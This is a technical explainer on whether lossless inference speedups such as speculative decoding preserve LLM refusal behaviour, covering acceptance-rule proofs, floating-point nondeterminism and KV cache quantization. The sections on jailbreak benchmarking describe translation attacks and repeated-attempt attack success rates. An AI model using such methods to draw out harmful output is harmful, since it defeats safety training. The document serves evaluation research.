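# Do lossless speedups of language model inference preserve safety behaviour in practice?

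## How language models are served faster, and what "lossless" means

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Running a model for users, which engineers call *serving* or *inference*, is expensive because each piece requires a pass through billions of parameters. Companies use various methods to make generation faster or cheaper. Some, most notably speculative decoding, are proven to keep the model's output statistically the same. Others are approximations, which vendors and users often treat as harmless because benchmark scores barely change.

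Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, even when users try to trick them. Researchers often test this behaviour without any speedups, so their tests don't show whether it holds on a real server with the speedups switched on.

### From probabilities to text

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

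p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the *temperature*, a setting that the operator or user chooses. The server draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most probable tokens. At temperature zero, the server always takes the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*. Many servers also exclude unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p.

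Temperature can change how often a model refuses harmful requests. Suppose that, after a hypothetical harmful request, the model at temperature 1 gives 90% probability to "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and 10% to "Sure". One reply in ten then begins by complying. At temperature 0.5 the share falls to about 1.2%, and under greedy decoding (temperature zero) the model refuses every time. A single test at temperature zero would therefore miss the compliant replies that occur at higher temperatures. The gap in probability between the top two tokens, the *token margin*, also matters, because a small numerical disturbance can change which token ranks first when the gap is narrow but not when it is wide.

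### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

A server handles each request in two phases. *Prefill* runs the whole prompt through the model and produces the first output token, and *decode* produces the remaining tokens one by one. At each step the newest token "attends" to all earlier ones, meaning the model compares the new token's query vector with each earlier token's key vector and uses the results to mix the earlier tokens' value vectors. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change between steps, so servers store them in a *KV cache* and reuse them. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many ways to make that cache smaller.

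The cache gets large in long conversations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each per token. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 128 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 128,000 tokens needs about 16 gigabytes, roughly as much as the model's weights.

Decode also uses the processor inefficiently. In *Inside vLLM*, a walk-through of the widely used open-source serving engine vLLM, Gordic explains that arithmetic usually limits prefill while memory bandwidth limits decode, because the GPU has to load all the weights and the cache to compute one token. Serving systems reduce this waste by processing many requests together, so that each read of the weights serves all of them. Early systems formed a fixed batch and waited until every request in it had finished. Under *continuous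 batching*, which *GAUSS* (2026) credits to a system named Orca, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones join after every token step. A user's request therefore shares a changing batch with other users' requests. If the arithmetic were exact, those other requests would not affect the answer.

### Exact methods and lossy methods

An *exact method* is a speedup that would leave the output distribution unchanged if computers never rounded. Batching is exact, and so is *chunked prefill*, which splits a long prompt into pieces so that it does not delay decoding for other requests. *Prefix caching* is also exact. It saves the keys and values of an opening that many prompts share, such as a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and reuses them for later requests that start the same way. Exact attention kernels are GPU routines that compute the ordinary attention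 formula in a more efficient order. The best known is FlashAttention, which computes attention in tiles to reduce memory traffic, as *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes.

Speculative decoding is also exact, though this is less obvious because it uses a second model. A small *draft model* proposes several tokens, and the large *target model* checks them all in one parallel pass, accepting or replacing each under a strict rule based on the two models' probabilities. Red Hat, a software company that contributes to vLLM, gives the example of a draft that proposes "for loop in range" where the target model would have written "for i in range". The server keeps "for", discards everything after it and adds "i". The draft doesn't have to come from a language model. One variant that needs little compute looks for an earlier match to the last few tokens and proposes whatever came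 next. A bad draft slows generation, but under the strict rule it should not affect what users read.

*Lossy methods* change the computed distribution even in perfect arithmetic. The largest family compresses the KV cache. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16, and some of the schemes that Jiang and colleagues list average under 2. Eviction drops the entries that seem least important, and merging combines several entries into one. *Quantized attention* performs the attention arithmetic itself in low precision, and it is often combined with cache quantization. For example, when an operator sets vLLM's cache to FP8, an 8-bit number format, the engine also runs the whole attention computation in FP8 (Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*). Results for "the FP8 cache" in vLLM therefore usually reflect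 both changes.

Two more lossy methods apply when the model chooses a token. *Relaxed acceptance* is speculative decoding with a looser rule, which accepts some draft tokens that the strict rule would reject. *Approximate top-k* finds the most probable tokens with a shortcut that can miss some of them.

"Theoretically lossless" describes only the exact class of speedups. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* documentation applies the phrase to that method "up to the precision limits of hardware numerics", and adds that the engine does not guarantee stable token probabilities from run to run. Red Hat correctly contrasts the method with quantization, which slightly reduces accuracy, but overstates the match by calling the final output "identical" to that of ordinary generation.

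Sellers and builders of lossy methods use very similar language. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 2026) describes a Google method that compresses the cache to 3 bits per number with "zero accuracy loss". Its tests covered small open models on tasks such as finding a fact in a long document. *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant* (Kurtić, Goin and Marques) tested the method on larger models and harder problems, and the 3-bit variants lost about 20 points on difficult mathematics and coding with one reasoning model. The FP8 cache, which is compressed less, has a better record. NVIDIA's *FP8 KV Cache* documentation says "No accuracy degradation expected for most use cases", and Kurtić and colleagues recommend FP8 as the default for cache quantization. Both statements concern accuracy, but other behaviour could also change.

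### Three meanings of "unchanged"

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for three different claims.

- *The same text.* The server produces the same tokens as before, one for one. This is easy to check, but it makes sense as a test only under greedy decoding or with carefully controlled randomness. Red Hat's own sample code sets the temperature to 0.7, where even the unaccelerated model writes something different on each run.
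- *The same distribution.* Every possible reply is exactly as likely as it was before. The proof for speculative decoding concerns this claim. Nobody can confirm it by reading a handful of outputs.
- *The same score.* The average on some benchmark has not moved. This is the weakest claim of the three and the usual evidence for lossy methods.

The same distribution implies the same expected score on any test, including tests of refusal, and the same greedy text, barring exact ties. But matching test scores or greedy text does not imply the same distribution. If greedy text matches on a thousand prompts, that shows only that the most likely token was the same at each step. In the made-up case above, "Sure" could have risen from 10% to 30% without changing the greedy text.

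Two models can also get the same score while giving different answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed models with their originals question by question. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points across six compression schemes and seven tasks, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, changes they called *flips*. Most of the schemes quantized the model's weights, but the same reasoning applies to caches.

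Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can nearly balance, even though a multiple-choice question has one right option and several wrong ones. Models tend to favour their chosen option by a smaller margin on questions they get wrong, so the same disturbance changes more of those answers. In one of Dutta and colleagues' tests, on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 4-bit quantization, 5.0% of the correct answers changed and 13.2% of the incorrect ones did. Suppose those rates applied to 1,000 hypothetical four-option questions, of which the original model got 600 right. Thirty right answers would become wrong. About 53 wrong answers would change, and if 40% of those landed on the right option (blind chance would give a third), 21 would become right. Accuracy would fall from 60.0% to 59.1%, a drop most teams would accept, although 51 of the 1,000 answers would have switched between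 right and wrong.

Caches show the pattern just as clearly. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) ran 3,380 mathematics, knowledge and programming problems through a 4-billion-parameter model in vLLM. Compared with one run of the reference setup, the FP8 cache made 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong. Exact methods can also flip answers. With prefix caching on, the model's solution to one word problem matched the reference for the first 46% of its characters, then added one extra word and reached 13 instead of the reference's 26. A server also flips some answers with its configuration unchanged, so a count of flips means little without that baseline.

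Perplexity, the other standard check on compression, has the same weakness. It measures how well a model predicts a text by averaging the log-probabilities the model assigns to the text's actual tokens. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization's effect on those log-probabilities looked roughly like symmetric noise. Symmetric noise averages out, so perplexity can stay the same while individual predictions change a lot. They therefore prefer measures of distance from the original model when the goal is a drop-in replacement, such as the flip rate or the KL divergence (how far one probability distribution lies from another).

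How much a flip matters for safety depends on whether an operator cares about overall exposure or about particular prompts. If a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests both before and after a change, but 20 flip from refusal to compliance and 20 flip the other way, overall exposure is unchanged. However, an operator who checked those particular prompts before launch and relied on the result now has 20 failures that the check did not find.

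### How researchers score safety behaviour

The behaviours that matter here are refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, resisting jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a refusal), following the system prompt, and reasoning correctly.

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that refused everything would score perfectly, so researchers also measure *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. A typical test prompt, from the evaluation suite *aiXamine* (2025), is "how to kill a Python process". *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance (unsafe answers to toxic prompts) in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between them (−0.03). Llama-3-8B declined 11% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B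 declined 0.3% and gave unsafe answers to 30%. A speedup could change one rate without changing the other, so a study that reports only one could miss the change.

Measuring refusals also requires deciding what counts as one. A simple method is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which *FalseReject* (2025) criticises as imprecise and liable to miss subtle refusals. *FalseReject* uses three labels: direct refusal, safe partial help and full compliance. The usual alternative to phrase searching is to use a second language model as a judge. Hasan and Biswas used two such judges, which agreed well about over-refusal but much less about whether an answer was harmful.

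The standard measure for jailbreaks is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that draw harmful help from the model. This rate can depend mostly on the grading method. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored attacks that translate a request into a less common language. Phrase matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase, gave a rate of 96.0%, while a judge model gave 2.7%. In many of the supposed successes, the model had only translated the request back into English, so the response contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful help. Phrase matching is a particular hazard in studies of lossy caches, because if compression garbles the output, the refusal phrases disappear and the nonsense is counted as a jailbreak.

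The number of attempts also matters. Studies often count a request as broken if any one of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 1%, where at least one of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time. If a speedup raised p to 2%, the change would be hard to detect with one attempt per request, but the chance of at least one success in 90 would rise to 84%. An exact method leaves p unchanged, so it preserves whatever weakness the target model already had.

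Prompt sets can be faulty too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses a study whose highest success rates came from prompts about political activities, many of which were not harmful in any ordinary sense. A model that starts answering such prompts in a before-and-after comparison may have become less over-cautious without becoming less safe.

The other two behaviours are easier to grade. Testers usually score obedience to a system prompt by including a rule that a program can check, such as a required format or a secret word, and counting the violations. For reasoning, they compare the final answer with the known one or run the model's code against tests. Rane graded the output of three full runs twice, 10,140 answers in all, and no grade changed. Grading is seldom this consistent in refusal studies that rely on a judge model, and some of the flips they report may come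 from the judge.

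## What the proof of speculative decoding guarantees

Two teams invented speculative decoding independently. Google Research published first, with *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022). DeepMind followed about two months later with *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023), which has the same acceptance rule and essentially the same proof. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and holds for any draft model, including one that never refuses a request.

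Below, p(x) is the probability that the target model gives to token x after the text so far, and q(x) is the probability that the draft model gives to it. (Chen and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.)

### One round of the algorithm

1. The draft model writes k tokens one after another, drawing each from q.
2. The target model reads the text so far plus all k draft tokens in one parallel pass. This produces k + 1 distributions, one for each drafted position and one for the position after the last draft token.
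3. The server goes through the draft tokens from left to right and accepts token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). To do so it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the token if the number is no larger than p(x)/q(x).
4. At the first rejection, the server discards that token and every draft token after it. It then draws a replacement from the *residual distribution*, p′(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σ_y max(0, p(y) − q(y)).
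5. If the server accepts all k tokens, it draws one more token from the target's distribution for the next position.

Each round therefore adds between 1 and k + 1 tokens. The server has to discard all tokens after a rejected one because the draft model generated them to follow a token that is no longer in the text.

The acceptance test rejects some occurrences of tokens that the draft model proposes more often than the target model would. The residual distribution contains only the tokens that the draft model proposes less often than the target model would, each with probability proportional to its shortfall.

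### Why each token follows the target

A token x can reach the output as an accepted draft or as a replacement. The probability that the draft model proposes x and the server accepts it is

q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

Adding this up over all tokens gives the overall chance of acceptance, so the chance of rejection is

1 − Σ_y min(p(y), q(y)) = Σ_y max(0, p(y) − q(y)).

The right-hand side is also the denominator of p′. When we multiply the chance of rejection by p′(x), the two cancel, and the probability that x appears as a replacement is max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The total is

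min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

If p(x) is larger than q(x), the sum is q(x) + p(x) − q(x). If q(x) is larger, it is p(x) + 0. Both equal p(x), so the sum does not depend on q(x).

The chance of rejection equals the *total variation distance* between p and q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. The more closely the draft model resembles the target, the more of its tokens are accepted.

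### A refusal with an unsafe draft

Suppose a user sends a harmful request. The target model would begin its reply with "Sorry" 90% of the time, but the draft model has had little safety training and mostly proposes tokens that begin a compliant reply.

| First token | Target p | Draft q | Chance of acceptance once drafted | Output as accepted draft | Output as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
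| "Sorry" | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| "Sure" | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| "Here" | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |

The server accepts 0.20 + 0.07 + 0.03 = 30% of drafted tokens and rejects 70%. Every replacement is "Sorry", because it is the only token that the draft model proposes too rarely. The server therefore outputs "Sorry" 20% + 70% = 90% of the time, as it would without the draft model.

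The result is the same with a draft model that never refuses. If q is 0 for "Sorry", 0.60 for "Sure" and 0.40 for "Here", the server rejects 90% of drafted tokens and replaces each with "Sorry".

So an unsafe draft model reduces speed. Leviathan and colleagues show that if the server accepts each draft token with the same independent probability α, a round with k draft tokens produces (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α) tokens on average. With five draft tokens per round, that is 3.69 tokens at α = 0.8 and 1.43 at α = 0.3. Even at α = 0, each pass of the target model yields one token, as in ordinary generation, but the operator must also run the draft model. The slowdown may not last long in a refusal, because even a weak draft model may continue the text quite well after "Sorry".

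The residual distribution is easy to get wrong. If a programmer drew the replacement from p instead, "Sorry" would be generated with probability 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.83, and the share of replies that begin by complying would rise from 10% to 17%. Leviathan and colleagues describe a version that falls back on p and stays exact, but it requires a stricter acceptance test, which would accept only 22% of drafts in this example.

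*A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no rule that accepts or replaces a single draft in this way and preserves the target model's distribution rejects fewer tokens on average than speculative decoding does. Accepting more tokens from the same single draft therefore requires changing the output distribution, as relaxed acceptance does.

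### From one token to a whole reply

Chen and colleagues prove the result for one token, and Yin and colleagues extend it to whole sequences by induction. The induction assumes that after t tokens, every possible text has the same probability under speculative decoding as under the target model alone. This is true at t = 0, when there is only the prompt. The one-token result applies to the next position, with p and q both conditioned on those t tokens, so the next token has the target's conditional probability. Multiplying this by the probability of the first t tokens gives the probability of the text with t + 1 tokens, which therefore also equals the target's. The same step repeats until the reply ends.

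Speculative decoding therefore doesn't change the expected refusal rate, attack success rate or share of correct answers on any individual prompt. An attacker who knows which draft model the server uses can't write a prompt that makes harmful text more likely than it would be from the target model alone.

The "target" is whichever model does the checking. Chen and colleagues point out that operators can combine speculative decoding with quantization. If they quantize the target, the proof guarantees that speculative decoding preserves the quantized model's behaviour, including any damage that quantization did to its refusals.

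When the server samples, the proof guarantees the same distribution of replies, but not the same text. Leviathan and colleagues claim "identical outputs" in their abstract, but their theorem concerns the distribution. Chen and colleagues explain that they could not expect matching texts, partly because speculative and ordinary generation use random numbers differently. Even two speculative servers with the same target model and random seed can write different replies if their draft models differ. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) discusses a stronger property, *drafter invariance*, under which fixed random numbers give the same text whatever the draft model. The standard rule lacks this property when sampling, so different replies with and without the speedup don't contradict the proof.

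Chen and colleagues also tested speculative decoding with DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla as the target model and a 4-billion-parameter draft model. Generation ran 1.9 to 2.5 times as fast. The score on the programming benchmark HumanEval was 47.0% with speculation and 45.1% without, which corresponds to 77 and 74 problems solved out of 164. A three-problem gap is consistent with the theorem, but one benchmark is weak evidence that the output distributions are the same, so the guarantee rests almost entirely on the proof.

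### Greedy decoding

Leviathan and colleagues treat greedy decoding as sampling from an adjusted distribution, in which the target's top token has probability 1 and every other token has 0. The server therefore keeps a draft token if it is the target's top token and otherwise replaces it with that token. In the refusal example, the server always replaces a drafted "Sure" with "Sorry", the target's top token.

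By the same induction, the whole text matches what the target would have written by itself, token for token. According to *Look Back, Draft Ahead* (Moradi, Pourranjbar and colleagues, 2026), this requires speculative and ordinary generation to break ties in the same way, apply the same adjustments to the scores, and stop at the same end marker or length limit. The check must also compute the same scores as ordinary generation would. On real hardware, checking several tokens together does disturb the scores numerically. *Vision Is Not Overhead* (2026) proves that greedy text can differ only where the token margin is smaller than this disturbance.

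### What the proof assumes

The proof takes p and q as given, so its result holds on a real server only if the software supplies the correct values and uses them as the rule requires.

The proof's best-known premise is exact arithmetic. Chen and colleagues say their result holds "within hardware numerics", because rounding slightly changes the target model's probabilities.

The parallel pass must also give each position the same distribution that the target would have computed one token at a time. After a rejection, the KV cache still holds keys and values for the discarded tokens, and the server has to delete, overwrite or ignore them. If the server replaces a rejected "Sure" with "Sorry" but leaves the entry for "Sure" where the model can attend to it, the target continues the refusal while attending to a word that is not in the text. The acceptance rule would then reproduce a distribution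 that differs from the one the target would compute from the actual text.

Temperature, top-k and top-p all change the target distribution p, so the server must also apply them before the acceptance test. In the refusal example, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only "Sorry", whose probability of 0.90 already meets the threshold, so ordinary generation always refuses. A speculative server that skipped this truncation in the acceptance test would comply 10% of the time.

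Similarly, q has to be the distribution from which the server actually drew the draft token. Suppose an engineer speeds up drafting by always taking the draft model's most probable token, "Sure", but leaves its recorded probability at 0.50. The server then accepts "Sure" with probability 0.07/0.50 = 0.14 and otherwise outputs "Sorry", so "Sure" appears 14% of the time instead of 7%.

The draft may use different sampling settings from the target as long as q is computed with those settings. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (Meng, 2026) uses the same temperature and top-p for both models, and sets q to zero for the few tokens in the target's vocabulary but not the draft's. These tokens can still reach the output as replacements for rejected draft tokens, and they appear with the same probability as under the target alone.

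The acceptance test also needs fresh random numbers. If the server reused the number it used to draw the draft token, the test result would depend on that draw, and multiplying the probabilities as the proof does would no longer be valid.

The proof also assumes that the decision whether to check a draft token does not depend on that token or any later one. This matters in busy systems, where engineers want to skip the check for draft tokens that will probably fail. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which the Chinese company DeepSeek has deployed for live users of its V4 models. Suppose a server checks the draft in the refusal example only when it is "Sure", and otherwise ignores the draft and draws a token from p. The server outputs "Sure" as an accepted draft 7% of the time. It ignores the draft in half of cases, and drawing from p in those cases adds another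 0.50 × 0.07 = 3.5%. The total probability of "Sure" is then 10.5% instead of 7%, although the server applied the strict rule correctly every time it used it.

This kind of mistake was possible in DSpark, which estimates the chance that each draft token will pass, using the token drafted just before it. A scheduler that compared all possible cut-off points in hindsight would let a token influence whether the server checks it. Cheng and colleagues avoid this with a scheduler that goes through the tokens in order and stops as soon as adding another would lower the estimated throughput, so each decision depends only on what came earlier.

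Some of these premises are easy to test. Meng found that the observed acceptance rate matched the formula's prediction to within 0.0004, and also ran the sampler on made-up distributions where the correct output was known. Both checks could miss a stale cache entry, which corrupts p before the acceptance rule uses it.

### Drafts without probabilities, and drafts with branches

Some drafting methods are deterministic, such as a lookup in the earlier text, which proposes a token without a probability. Moradi and colleagues show that the strict rule still applies if the server treats the proposal as having q = 1. The server accepts the proposed token x with probability p(x). If it rejects x, it removes x from p, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from them. If the lookup always proposed "Sure" in the refusal example, the server would accept it 7% of the time. In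 the other 93% of cases, it would choose "Sorry" with probability 0.90/0.93 and "Here" with probability 0.03/0.93, so their overall probabilities would be exactly 0.90 and 0.03, as in the target. The lookup may use any method to pick its proposal, provided it doesn't use the random numbers that later decide the target's choice.

Other systems propose several candidates for the same position, and the server can't repeat the same test unchanged after rejecting one. *LOOPSPEC* (Cho, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct procedure for two candidates. If the server rejects the first candidate, it tests the second against the residual distribution p′ instead of p. If it rejects the second too, it subtracts that candidate's draft distribution from p′ in the same way as before and draws from what is left.

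In the refusal example, p′ puts all its probability on "Sorry", so a second candidate "Sure" is always rejected. This is correct because the first test already gives "Sure" its full 7% probability. If the server tested each new candidate against p instead, "Sure" would get another chance each time. It would be output 11.9% of the time with two candidates, approaching 23% with many. This error would make an unsafe draft dangerous, and the danger would grow with the number of candidates.

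Many engines arrange candidates in a tree, where alternative continuations share their opening tokens and the target checks all branches in one pass. Yin and colleagues credit an earlier system, SpecInfer, with a proof that this method can preserve the target's distribution. For greedy decoding, *Vision Is Not Overhead* proves the stronger result that any candidate tree yields the target's exact text, except in near-ties. The tree affects only how many tokens each round adds. Both kinds of proof require that each token attend only to its ancestors in the tree. If a token could attend to a neighbouring branch, the target would again be computing p for the wrong text.

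### When the distribution is only nearly preserved

Real servers round numbers, and some methods change the distribution on purpose. If the altered server's distribution at each step is within a total variation distance e of the original's, the probability of any event over a reply of n tokens changes by at most n × e. An event here is anything definable from the text, such as the reply refusing or containing a working exploit.

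The strict rule gives a short proof that an altered server and the original model can disagree about an event in at most n × e of cases, where n is the number of tokens and e is an upper limit on the distance between their distributions at each position. In the proof, the altered server is the draft model and writes the whole reply, and the original model is the target and checks it. The chance of rejection at each position equals the distance between the two distributions, so the chance of one or more rejections in n tokens is at most n × e. If no token is rejected, the checked reply is the same as the altered server's, so the two systems can disagree only when there is a rejection.

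Yin and colleagues' exact formula for the expected number of rejections makes this slightly more general by replacing the worst-case distance with an average. The formula adds up the average distance at each position along text that the original model writes. The average has to come from the prompts in question, because a distance measured on ordinary chat gives no bound for jailbreak prompts, where the two systems might differ much more.

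If e = 0.0001 and n = 2,000, the bound is 0.2, so a refusal rate of 95% could in principle fall to 75%. Compounding the steps as 1 − (1 − e)^n gives a slightly tighter bound of about 0.18. A server would come near this limit only if the errors at nearly every step changed the refusal rate in the same direction, for instance if each of the 2,000 tokens added a new 1-in-10,000 chance of switching from refusal to compliance. Errors in different directions would partly cancel.

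The bound is much tighter for events that depend only on the start of a reply. If the first 10 tokens determine whether a reply counts as a refusal, n is 10 and the refusal rate can change by at most 0.1 percentage points. For a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers, n is in the thousands and the bound is correspondingly looser.

Rare outputs are a bigger problem, because total variation distance limits the difference between two probabilities, not their ratio. For example, a target model might begin its answer to some dangerous request with "Sure" once in a million attempts. If a software fault makes the server accept one draft token in 10,000 without checking it, the distance per token is at most 0.0001. But if the draft model proposes "Sure" half the time, the fault adds 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.00005 to the probability of "Sure", raising it from 0.000001 to about 0.000051,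 a 51-fold increase. The safety of the draft model therefore matters under such a fault. An attacker who tries 10,000 times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one such answer, up from 1%. A tester would need nearly 59,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

A limit on the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one would protect rare outputs better. If no token could become more than 1.0001 times as likely as before, no reply of 2,000 tokens could become more than 1.0001^2000 ≈ 1.22 times as likely, so the chance of a one-in-a-million reply would rise to at most about 1.22 in a million. Leviathan and colleagues describe a relaxed acceptance rule with a similar guarantee, but with much looser limits. With a limit of 2 per token, a sequence of 10 tokens could become 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely.

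Under greedy decoding, a tiny difference between distributions can change the text completely. Meng gives the example of two almost tied tokens, to which the original model assigns probabilities of 0.50005 and 0.49995, and the altered server swaps the two numbers. The distance between the distributions is only 0.0001, so hardly anyone could tell them apart under sampling. Under greedy decoding, however, the original model and the altered server always output different tokens at that point. The bound of n × e still holds, but e must now be the distance between the adjusted distributions, which put all their probability on a single token. At a swapped near-tie, that distance is 1.

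## Why rounding makes exact methods give different text

Tokens with nearly equal scores do swap rank on real servers, because exact methods slightly change the model's scores. Batching, chunked prefill, prefix caching and speculative decoding use the same formula for the scores, but they change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. That order affects the result because the GPU rounds as it adds.

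### Sums that depend on order

Computers store most numbers in *floating point*, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230. Adding another 4 has the same result. If it adds the two 4s together first, the total is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Floating-point addition is therefore *non-associative*, which means (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example of eight numbers that can add up to 102 different totals, depending on the order.

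The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. The table shows the gap between neighbouring numbers that each format can store, just above 1 and between 16 and 32. Next-token scores can reach the higher range.

| Format | Total bits | Bits for the fraction | Gap just above 1 | Gap between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.016 |
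| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (common variant) | 8 | 3 | 0.125 | 2 |

BF16 is the usual format for running models. It covers the same range of magnitudes as FP32, but has fewer bits for precision than FP16. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078, the next number after 1 that the format can represent. Starting with 0.0016 + 1 gives 1, because the sum rounds down, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

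GPU routines often keep running totals in FP32 and round only the final result to BF16. This reduces the error, but a tiny difference in the total can still change which way it rounds. FP8 is so coarse that converting a BF16 cache to it changes the stored values substantially, whatever the order of addition, so an FP8 cache counts as lossy.

### Why other people's requests matter

A GPU has many cores that work in parallel, and each kernel divides its work among them. With a large batch, a kernel can give every core whole sums to compute. With a small batch that would leave cores idle, so the kernel often splits each sum among several cores and adds their partial totals at the end. Engineers call this *split-K* in matrix multiplication. Splitting a sum this way adds the same numbers in different groups.

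A user's results can vary with the load on the server, because the load determines the batch size. When researchers at Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row alone on a GPU and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to the unpredictable order in which parallel threads finish. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this common explanation, because its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and every result was identical to the last bit. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that other users' requests affect a token's scores only through the way the GPU groups its additions, not through their content.

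Speculative decoding can change the rounding even with a single user, because the target model processes several tokens at once instead of one, and the kernels may group their sums differently for the larger input.

Chunked prefill can make the grouping depend on the length of another user's prompt. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example from SGLang, another open-source serving engine. Two prompts have 6,000 tokens each, the server processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time, and attention works in blocks of 2,048. The first prompt and one block of the second leave room for 144 more tokens, so the server splits the second prompt's next block. If the first prompt had been shorter, the split would have come elsewhere.

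Prefix caching can also move these boundaries. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that handles 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones separately, in blocks of 32. The kernel uses three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, whereas all 128 tokens processed together would fill exactly four.

### From the last bits to a different answer

Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, measured the effect on an Apple laptop with a quantized model. Processing the last five tokens of a context in one batch instead of one at a time shifted the scores by up to roughly 0.1, even without a draft model. That was enough to change the top token where the two leading probabilities were 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points apart. In FP32 on the laptop's CPU, speculative and ordinary greedy decoding gave identical text on all five test prompts.

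A shift of 0.1 is small compared with most token margins. In the earlier refusal example, where "Sorry" had 90% probability and "Sure" 7%, the gap between their scores is ln(0.90/0.07) ≈ 2.55, so greedy decoding would still refuse. If the server samples, lowering the score of "Sorry" by 0.1 cuts its probability from 90% to 89.1%. In general, a small change d in one token's score changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)d. For d = 0.1, this is about 2.5 percentage points at p = 0.5 and 0.1 points at p = 0.99.

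In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) report measurements that fit this formula. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside varying other requests, on four models and four types of accelerator. The scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were not close to 0 or 1. The model's maker and size made little difference. It should therefore be possible to estimate from one run how susceptible an answer is to rounding, by counting the tokens whose probabilities were not close to 0 or 1.

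Once a token changes, the model continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

Gond and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran 350 chat requests alone and then again on a busy server. The two responses to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but almost nothing matched after the first difference. Their comparison exaggerates how much the meaning changes, because it goes position by position and one extra word shifts every later token.

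These differences don't have to push answers in a particular direction. Liu, Yu and colleagues benchmarked speculative decoding in vLLM at temperature zero and measured the length of replies to 500 chat prompts. Without speculation, replies averaged 737 tokens at batch size 1, 674 at 32 and 714 at 128. With EAGLE, which drafts tokens using a small add-on to the target model, they averaged 731, 693 and 709 at the same batch sizes. The researchers take the lack of a consistent direction as a sign that rounding caused the differences, rather than a software bug. That is plausible, but some bugs would also produce differences in both directions.

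### Errors that stay in the cache

The KV cache carries rounding errors forward, because every later token attends to the stored values. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) tests this by running TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, in both BF16 and FP16. It examines 59 mathematics prompts on which the two formats produced different greedy texts. When the researchers recomputed the step where the texts diverged from scratch, without the stored caches, the two formats agreed on 25 of the 59 prompts, so errors in the caches had caused the difference in those cases.

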